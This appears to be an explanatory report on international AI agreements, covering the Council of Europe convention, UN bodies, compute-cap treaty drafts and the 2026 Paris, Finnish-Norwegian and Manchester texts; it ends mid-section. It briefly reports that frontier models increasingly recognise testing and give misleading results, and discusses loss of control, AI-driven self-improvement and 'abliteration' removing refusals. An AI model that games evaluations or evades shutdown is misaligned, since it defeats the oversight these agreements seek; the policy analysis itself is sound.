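# International AI agreements on safety testing, shared data and protection for smaller countries

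## What an international AI agreement is, and what exists so far

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a text in which governments agree on what they will require of the companies that build AI, what information they will share with one another, and what help they will give. Similar agreements already govern nuclear material, civil aviation and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but much less exists for AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has written an AI treaty that is not yet in force. The United Nations has created a scientific panel and a forum for talks on AI. Neither the treaty nor the UN bodies set common safety tests for the most capable AI models.

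If a group of states wanted such tests, along with shared data and some protection for countries that build no leading models of their own, they would have to decide which models the agreement covers, who tests them, and whether a regulator in Nairobi should accept a test run in London. They would also need a way to detect violations. If they pooled accident reports, or health records for research, they would have to agree on who may see the data and who profits from it. A country with few AI specialists would reasonably ask what it gains by signing.

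Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, put the United States' share of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75% and China's at 15%. An agreement that included neither country could still be useful, but it would miss most of the industry.

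### Frontier models, evaluations and institutes

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. This definition is difficult to use in a treaty because a model at the frontier when negotiations begin may be ordinary by the time parliaments vote.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers might check whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether a user can talk it out of refusing a dangerous request. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that leading systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them and can produce misleading results. It also argued that testers should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, setting and users, rather than the model alone. English-language tests also cannot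 catch errors that appear only in other languages. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Some countries put "security" or "standards" in the name instead, as Britain does with its AI Security Institute. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links the national institutes. Most countries have nothing comparable, and the Panel found that even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

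### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A declaration is a political statement by governments. It creates no legal duty, so leaders can finish one at a summit without parliamentary approval. A pledge by companies does even less to commit states, because no state has promised anything. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak.

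A treaty becomes binding in stages and creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. The clauses of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, illustrate this process (Council of Europe, 2024).

By signing a treaty, a government shows that it accepts the text and intends to ratify it, but it does not take on the treaty's duties until it does so. To ratify, the state deposits a formal document of consent with the treaty's keeper, here the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. In most democracies parliament has a say first, and domestic law often has to change as well, which can take years. Switzerland signed in March 2025. According to OFCOM, the Swiss communications office, the government is still preparing the bill that would write the convention into Swiss law, and public consultation on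 the draft should take place in spring 2027.

A state that has ratified a treaty may still have to wait, because a treaty normally needs a minimum number of ratifications before it enters into force, meaning that it becomes binding. The convention needs five, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the fifth ratification arrived on 10 January, the three months would end on 10 April and the convention would take effect on 1 May.

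The convention permits only one reservation, which is an opt-out from part of a treaty that a state declares when it joins. This reservation lets a federal state take on the duties in a way that respects the division of powers between its central government and its regions, provided that the central government itself complies. A party can withdraw at any time, without giving a reason, by sending a notice that takes effect three to four months later.

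A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the detail to later agreements, usually called protocols. For example, the Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to co-operate in broad terms on protecting the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol set limits on chemicals two years later. States can join the convention before they agree on the details, and a protocol binds only the states that ratify it. The preamble to the Council of Europe's AI convention provides for such "further instruments to address specific issues". The alternative, amending the convention itself, is slow because every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect.

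### The Council of Europe's convention

The convention is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Most of its articles require each party to "adopt or maintain measures" towards some end, but let the party choose the measures. The ends include transparency (with some way of identifying AI-generated content), accountability for harm, equality, privacy, and remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. Where a system significantly affects human rights, the people affected must have enough information to contest the decision and must be able to complain to an authority.

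Article 16, on managing risk, comes closest to AI safety as the term is used for frontier models. Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and must document them. They must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. They must require testing before a system's first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate", which each party judges for itself. The text contains no common test or list of dangerous capabilities, and it does not require parties to accept each other's test results.

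The duties also apply less strictly to companies than to governments. The convention covers public authorities and private firms acting for them. For all other private activity, a state may choose between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". According to their filed declarations, Norway will apply the principles to private actors, Ukraine chose other measures, and the European Union will rely on its own AI Act.

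Three exemptions narrow the scope further. The convention does not cover national defence. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although the European Commission (2025), in its proposal to EU governments, stressed that such activities must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. The convention also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

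For frontier models, the research exemption probably matters most. A company may train a model and use it internally for months before any customer sees it, and some of the most serious concerns, such as theft of the model or loss of control over it, arise during that period. A sufficiently dangerous experiment arguably falls under the exception for harmful testing, but a government that didn't want to investigate could easily cite the research exemption. Parties must still exchange information, "as appropriate", about AI's significant effects on rights and democracy, including risks that have come up in research, which gives them a useful but weak basis for sharing safety data.

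Enforcement is mostly domestic. Each party must set up or name an independent body to oversee compliance, and must report to the other parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The parties meet as a Conference of the Parties, which can discuss problems, make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably, but has no inspectors or penalties. As for countries with few resources, the convention encourages parties to help non-members act consistently with its terms and join, but it creates no fund for this.

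Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026. Fifteen are member states of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, Uruguay and the European Union. Only the EU has ratified the convention, at a meeting in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, including at least three from member states. It is not yet binding on any party, more than two years after it opened for signature in Vilnius.

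The United States and China are the two countries that matter most for frontier models. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, and China has not signed. A state that took no part in the drafting can join only after the convention is in force, and only if every existing party agrees to invite it.

The convention's drafters set out to protect rights, not to regulate laboratories, so it would be unfair to call it a failed AI safety treaty. It mostly offers a future agreement a legal structure: a conference of parties, a reporting duty, and room for a protocol on testing if enough states ever want one.

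### The United Nations track

The UN has two bodies on AI that include every country but don't bind any of them. The General Assembly created both by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and governments discuss that evidence at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, an open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality, and the United States and China have two each. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. The United Nations emphasised that members serve in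 a personal capacity, independent of any government or company. The Panel's remit excludes military AI, much as the convention excludes defence.

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July, according to the news agency IPS (2026). Four months is very little time for a survey covering topics from farming to cyberattacks, and the members describe it as a first version that they will keep revising. They express "broad" agreement with the findings but do not each endorse every point.

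Much of the report concerns what the members call the evidence dilemma, in which governments must either act now on weak evidence or wait for better evidence that may arrive too late. Existing rules do not help much. The Panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, fragmented and mostly at the company level, and found that they rarely measure whether anything works in practice. It also found a lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems.

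The Panel officially has no view on what governments should do about this, because its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and its report contains no formal recommendations. Some passages come close. The members describe regulating the design of persuasive systems, and not just their outputs, as the most urgent shift that governance requires. They also call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists, because they consider the existing summits and networks partial and ad hoc. They take no position on whether states should write a treaty or what limits it might contain. Secretary-General António Guterres openly pushed governments to act, telling them "Do not wait" in his remarks at the launch (United Nations, 2026). He also promised proposals to help countries build the capacity to deal with AI and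 share in its rewards.

The report went to the Global Dialogue, whose first substantive session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All UN member states can take part, alongside companies, academics and civil society groups. Participants compare national approaches and look for ways to make them work together. The United Nations says the Dialogue is "not a regulatory or enforcement body", and what delegates say there does not oblige their governments to act. The next session is due in New York in 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. That is in time for the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for both bodies.

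Governments and their advisers hold four main positions on what should come next. Some want a binding treaty that limits the development of the most powerful AI until there is good reason to think it is safe. Others would start with common tests and standards, an approach they associate with the Paris Declaration and the Manchester Compact. A third group, which works through the China-backed World AI Cooperation Organization, puts development and access to the technology ahead of restrictions. A fourth opposes any multinational treaty, arguing that it would hold back the states that comply and do little about those that cheat.

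## The case for a treaty that limits AI development

Supporters of a binding limit argue that nobody can show in advance that people will be able to control a much more capable model, so states should agree not to build one until somebody can.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, make this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A modern model's behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, that are set by an automated training process rather than by engineers. No one can tell from the weights why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. Developers therefore have no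 dependable way to give a model the aims they intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. Scher and colleagues do not expect companies to solve it in time, but their case for a treaty does not depend on that forecast. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

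This reasoning puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, calls for "affirmative evidence of safety" before a company may run certain dangerous projects. Ideally, a developer would explain how its system reaches conclusions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that Miotti and Wasil acknowledge nobody can do this yet and would accept broader risk assessments instead. Applied strictly, the standard would effectively ban these projects for now.

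Supporters want the limit to apply before training because a finished model is very hard to contain. Barnett (2026), who also co-wrote the Scher draft, writes in *The Closing Window* that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. Barnett adds that a state could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove to its rivals that no copies remained.

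### The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues

Article IV of the draft limits how much computing a training run can use, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before a model exists.

Governments would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to disclose its code, data and computing estimate, use only methods from an approved list, and obtain written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Officials could still halt the run if the model began to show worrying abilities. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

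A separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the main limit, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall those copies, so the draft lets people keep using them but limits how much they can improve them.

Article V would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s to keep the chips in a registered facility open to inspection. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. States would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work.

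The figure of 16 fits the training limits. At a realistic but optimistic rate, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore train a small model without permission but would struggle to train a banned one. The draft also requires monitoring of chip factories and creates a presumption against selling AI chips to states outside the agreement. If inspectors could not establish what a registered cluster was doing, its operator would have to switch it off.

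Article VIII restricts research, something Scher and colleagues admit is "normally a bad idea". It covers work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, allow training to be spread across unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips and their manufacture. Researchers could still work on specific applications such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis. To enforce the restrictions, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so this monitoring would be more practical than it sounds, though just as intrusive.

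An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Its members would have to agree on every new measure, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system day to day. The head of that body could change a compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The Council could also amend the agreement. Other parties could suggest amendments, but the draft doesn't require their consent, unlike the Council of Europe's convention.

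Enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII allows "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. These could target a state that never signed. Parties promise not to retaliate against actions that meet the article's conditions. A party may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

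The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and there is an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments might also want answers on misuse, unemployment and concentration of power first. Scher and colleagues accept that this could take decades.

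### A pause that depends on a finding

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would let companies continue past the compute threshold under supervision. AI safety institutes would choose the threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it over time. Scholefield and colleagues don't propose a number, and the earlier proposals they reviewed set the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

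Institutes or other public bodies would test models above the threshold during development, at intervals the institutes approve, with access to the models' inner workings. They could also demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a set level. Accredited private auditors would examine each company's security and risk management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, through misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the states in the treaty would have to make sure its development paused.

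If a company planned a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the Scher draft would make the run illegal from the start. The conditional treaty, assuming its threshold was below that figure, would let the company begin and make it stop only if an audit went badly. This approach sacrifices much less if the model turns out to be harmless, but it relies entirely on the audits, and Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe evaluations as an immature science.

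The wording also leaves open what happens when test results are inconclusive. In one sentence, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. In the next, a project pauses if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk. With inconclusive results, the first condition would stop the project and the second would let it continue. Such results seem likely enough that negotiators would have to choose between the two conditions. They would also have to decide whether one institute's finding is sufficient and what evidence would end a pause.

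### The 2023 compute cap

Both designs draw partly on an earlier paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), which proposed a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP and a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP. States would ban systems above the higher threshold. Developers of systems between the two would have to show that they followed rules such as those on information security, risk assessment and outside audits. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expected to fall as algorithms improved.

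The text provides for much less enforcement than the Scher draft. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and negotiate "in good faith" to create an international agency. The treaty would enter into force once only two states had ratified it, even if neither was the United States or China. A party could leave with six months' notice.

One outdated clause bans developing, possessing or using systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. In 2023, *Taking control* described that amount as roughly the size of ChatGPT. Read literally, the clause would now require governments to withdraw dozens of models, including some that anybody can download.

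The agency could lift the moratorium once it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence itself. Miotti and Wasil also favoured a multinational laboratory that would be allowed to work above the cap. Scholefield and colleagues reject any such exemption, which seems more consistent with the basic argument, because international ownership does not make a system controllable if nobody knows how to control it. Miotti has since made a blunter demand. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

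### Why one company or country cannot do it alone

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading American AI company Anthropic, announced that the company had voluntarily delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

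Anthropic delayed a single training run but did not stop its research. Modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, found that this delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. He expected more from Anthropic's 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for AI research. If applied throughout the period in which AI takes over that research, the wait would delay full automation of the research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei would like the law to require, would delay it by about two months.

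These are model outputs from a group that wants a much longer slowdown, and they offer little evidence about what would happen if a leading company stopped work altogether. But they suggest that the measures companies have so far been willing to take would not delay AI development by as many years as treaty supporters want.

A country that paused alone would face a similar problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next competitor would probably arrive within a couple of years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates that a leader that halts would keep its lead for longer. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It gets less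 from this source as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up. Both the six-month gap and the 12 months come from an AI Futures Project scenario and are not measurements.

Gan's model also poses a problem for treaty supporters, because a joint pause becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so each month a government that decides to cheat can reach the frozen frontier faster. The other side has less time to respond and must spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, both far short of decades. The Scher draft partly addresses this by restricting research on better chips and letting the Executive Council limit how many AI chips factories produce. Gan's result suggests that a long pause would depend heavily on these provisions.

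*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supports safety coordination with China but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because Amodei believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

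### Objections and replies

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a compute cap alone would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve models beneath it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and someone could train it in a week on 16 unregistered H100s. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the upper end, the same hundredfold fall would take under 14 months.

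Supporters reply that this is why the draft restricts research and allows officials to lower the thresholds. That reply holds only while progress depends on a few people whom governments can find. Barnett concedes that research limits would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves, and Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its successors without human help. Delay also weakens the thresholds, which would need revision before anyone signed. At the threefold rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would now achieve what took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount DeepSeek-V3 used, when Scher and colleagues released their draft in November 2025.

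**Political will.** Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that governments were not ready for such an agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated the point when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, writing that the political will "does not yet exist", and offered the proposal as a direction for policy. They therefore propose to proceed in stages, with binding limits coming later. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, then open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other of large training runs.

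In September 2026, American lawmakers presented a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). World leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination the same week. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed their call but asked for practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). Amodei also praised White House steps towards an incident hotline with China, which is similar to the early measures Scher and colleagues suggest. None of this commits the United States or China to a cap. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that people may respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents now.

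A pause would withhold medical and scientific advances that more capable models might bring. Scher and colleagues accept this loss, along with losses to industry and the end of the American lead. They argue that people could keep using existing models, that specialised systems could still improve, and that officials could exempt safe projects from the cap. These measures would preserve many benefits, but not those that only a more capable general-purpose model could provide. Whether those are worth giving up for decades depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely about that.

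An authoritarian government could abuse a body that tracks chips, approves training runs and monitors researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but consider the present course worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest multilateral controls, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards.

The draft treaty does little to spread power. The United States and China could rewrite the rules for everyone else, and they would also judge whether a military strike had been justified. Since the Council decides by consensus, either country could presumably block a finding against itself. The conditional treaty spreads power more widely, because a network of institutes would make the finding and each state would carry out the pause. But a government that wanted its own company to continue would be responsible for stopping it.

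## The case for common tests and standards

Many governments that worry about frontier models would start by agreeing on how to test the models, which outsiders may run the tests, and how developers report serious accidents, rather than by capping training. Binding rules, and perhaps an international institution, could develop from these agreements.

A government can join an effort to set common tests and standards without deciding whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. It only has to agree with other governments on, for example, how to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Treaty supporters need that agreement too. Under the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, a pause depends on AI safety institutes finding an unacceptable risk, and two institutes with different methods could easily disagree about the same model.

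Leaders have put this approach into three texts since September 2026, none of them a treaty: the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, and four "guardrails" that Britain wants to turn into a Manchester Compact.

### Who backs each text

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call on 21 September, the week leaders met at the UN in New York. A few days earlier, in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Støre had argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced.

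The original text of the Call, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), carries 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Press reports put the number of countries at 21 or 22. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Another leader may have joined overnight, since the list was still open, or someone may have counted Finland twice. The 20 countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

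The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September, two days after the launch. The Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. The Paris Declaration later listed the meeting among the efforts that had helped prepare for cooperation, but did not credit it with any decision.

President Macron hosted around 50 leaders, executives and researchers for the Paris talks on 9 November. The French call the resulting text the Paris Call, and the Dutch government published it as the Paris Declaration. Stanciuc reported six countries and ten companies the next day, but the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each. The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest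 Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia.

Only five countries appear on both lists. Germany, Singapore, Kenya and twelve others that backed the Call in September are missing from the Paris list, and so is the European Commission. The Paris text is longer and more specific, which may have deterred some governments, but the gap could also reflect whom Macron invited.

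So far, only the British government backs the Manchester Compact. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out its four principles to a committee of MPs on 30 November. He hopes the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will agree to a compact during Britain's presidency of the group in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the core principle is that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

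### The letter behind the British proposal

Burnham was responding partly to a letter of 29 November from Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). He read two passages aloud, which Byrne (2026) reproduces in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In the first, the directors warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. In the second, they said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that existing safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global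 action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The AI Security Institute explained the mechanism the next day in its *Technical primer*. More capable AI can do more of the research into AI, and that research can produce more capable AI. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement if people eventually play no part in it. This matters for common tests because capabilities might improve faster than testers can measure them or developers can build and check safeguards. The institute also noted that progress might slow down, and that people still set research priorities.

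Burnham went a little further than the directors did in the passages he read. He told the MPs that the prospect of AI building better AI without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". He also said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

### What the three texts contain

| | Call for Control | Paris Declaration | Manchester Compact (proposal) |
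|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | Test models before release and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess risks | Disclose capabilities and known risks, support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and be able to shut models down | Be open about risks, report incidents quickly, and let independent experts check how they manage risks |
| **Governments** | Coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to expertise | Build a common evaluation framework, publish non-sensitive findings, and protect whistleblowers | Be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in |
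| **International body** | Explore creating one | No new institution; explore a "cooperation mechanism" for incidents | None among the four principles |
| **Left vague** | Capability thresholds, who counts as qualified, and who makes testing compulsory | How much access evaluators get, and what follows from a bad result | Almost all the detail, including tests, deadlines and penalties |

The Call demands "mandatory pre-deployment testing", the strongest wording on testing in any of the three texts. But it addresses this demand to companies, which can hardly make a test mandatory for themselves, and no signatory promises to pass a law requiring it.

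In Paris the companies made their own, looser promises. They agreed to support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices. A developer that gives outsiders a few days with a finished model could argue that it already complies. The Call's standard of "sufficient access to assess risks" would be harder to meet, because an evaluator could at least say that the access was insufficient.

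The Paris text, however, covers more stages of a model's development and use. Developers promised fail-safe mechanisms to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. The Call's testing provision, like the Council of Europe's convention, leaves a gap for models that a company uses only internally. The Paris wording is weak because once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot control other people's copies. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which both signed, have published weights for some of their models. The developers acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", which removes a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but made no specific promise about it.

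Burnham raised the possibility that independent experts could work inside the laboratories. They could see how a model behaves during training and whether staff act on warning signs, which a short test at the end would probably miss. He left open who would employ the experts, whether they could publish their findings, and whether anyone would have to act on them.

**Governments.** All three texts involve some form of common standards, and the Paris signatories described the work in most detail. Their evaluation framework would cover loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold testing methods, benchmarking tools and results. They also want the Network to help make results comparable and available across regions. In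 principle, an official in Sierra Leone could then consult a test of a new model without needing the staff or computers to run it.

How useful this would be depends on what governments consider sensitive. Full details of a test in which a model helped design a pathogen should not go into a public repository, but other governments would need those results most. The signatories did not create a confidential channel for sharing them. Tests may also not be comparable even when their results are reported in comparable formats, and the Network's institutes have run joint exercises on this problem.

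The Paris signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents the same way and sharing timely information about them, but they set no deadline and create no duty to report. They were firmer about whistleblowers, committing policymakers to provide secure and confidential channels. They also acknowledged that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Such clarity may be important because a company that expects to pay for an accident abroad has a reason to test carefully even if nobody forces it to.

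The Call's signatories want countries in all regions to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, but their text includes no money for it. Britain has offered more tangible help by opening up the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries. The government's latest Budget added £500 million for a package that includes testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. It is unclear how much of this package would help anyone outside Britain.

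Only the Call proposes a new international institution. UN member states would "explore" creating one that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. If one threshold were a model that could do AI research without human help, for example, the arrival of such a model would prompt an emergency meeting. The signatories did not define any thresholds, and a meeting would not necessarily stop anything. Still, this proposal is the closest any of the three texts comes to a treaty organisation.

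Seven weeks later, the Paris signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism on incidents "would help". Five of the nine countries had signed the Call, so at least some governments accepted a weaker text so that leading companies and new states would join them. Burnham's four principles do not mention an institution either.

Some of the detail missing from the British proposal may arrive soon. The Prime Minister's Office promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. The institute had not yet published them when Burnham spoke to the MPs on 30 November. If they include specific tests and the level of access testers need, other governments will have a concrete proposal to accept or reject.

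### Starting before the largest powers agree

The best argument for the gradual route is that a few willing states can start now. Two institutes can agree on a common test method and try it on the same model, and a third can join later. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, needs the United States and China at its centre from the beginning.

Britain's experience suggests that common tests and standards can work. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the institute's evaluation tools, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. This happened in three years, without a treaty. Bilateral cooperation can add to it. The Cabinet Office's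 *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, covers AI security and international governance.

Companies can also join before their governments do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in Paris although the United States did not. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, so Washington was evidently not ignoring them. The Paris promises cover two of the leading American developers and a major cloud company without a vote in the US Senate. They do not cover Google or Meta, which did not sign, or any Chinese developer.

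Once several states share a test, each can write it into its own law, and a developer that wants customers in those countries would have to take it. A few countries with large markets could therefore influence companies whose home governments haven't joined any agreement. This would work less well for models that a company uses only internally, and a developer might stay out of a small market rather than take the test.

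The Manchester Compact would give up part of this advantage. The G20 decides by consensus, and the United States and China are both members, so either could block the compact or insist on weaker wording. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) supports using Britain's G20 presidency to seek global guardrails but considers American and Chinese support necessary. In September, Burnham called Britain an "honest broker" because of its relationships with the EU, the United States and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). President Trump has acknowledged some of the risks of AI but dismissed warnings of an existential threat as a "HOAX". A compact he could sign might therefore leave out the loss-of-control risk that prompted it.

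Britain and its partners could continue building tests with the Paris group while negotiating in the G20, and treat any American or Chinese signature as a gain. The danger is that diplomats spend 2027 weakening a G20 text to reach consensus and neglect the technical work, which does not require consensus.

### The objection that declarations bind nobody

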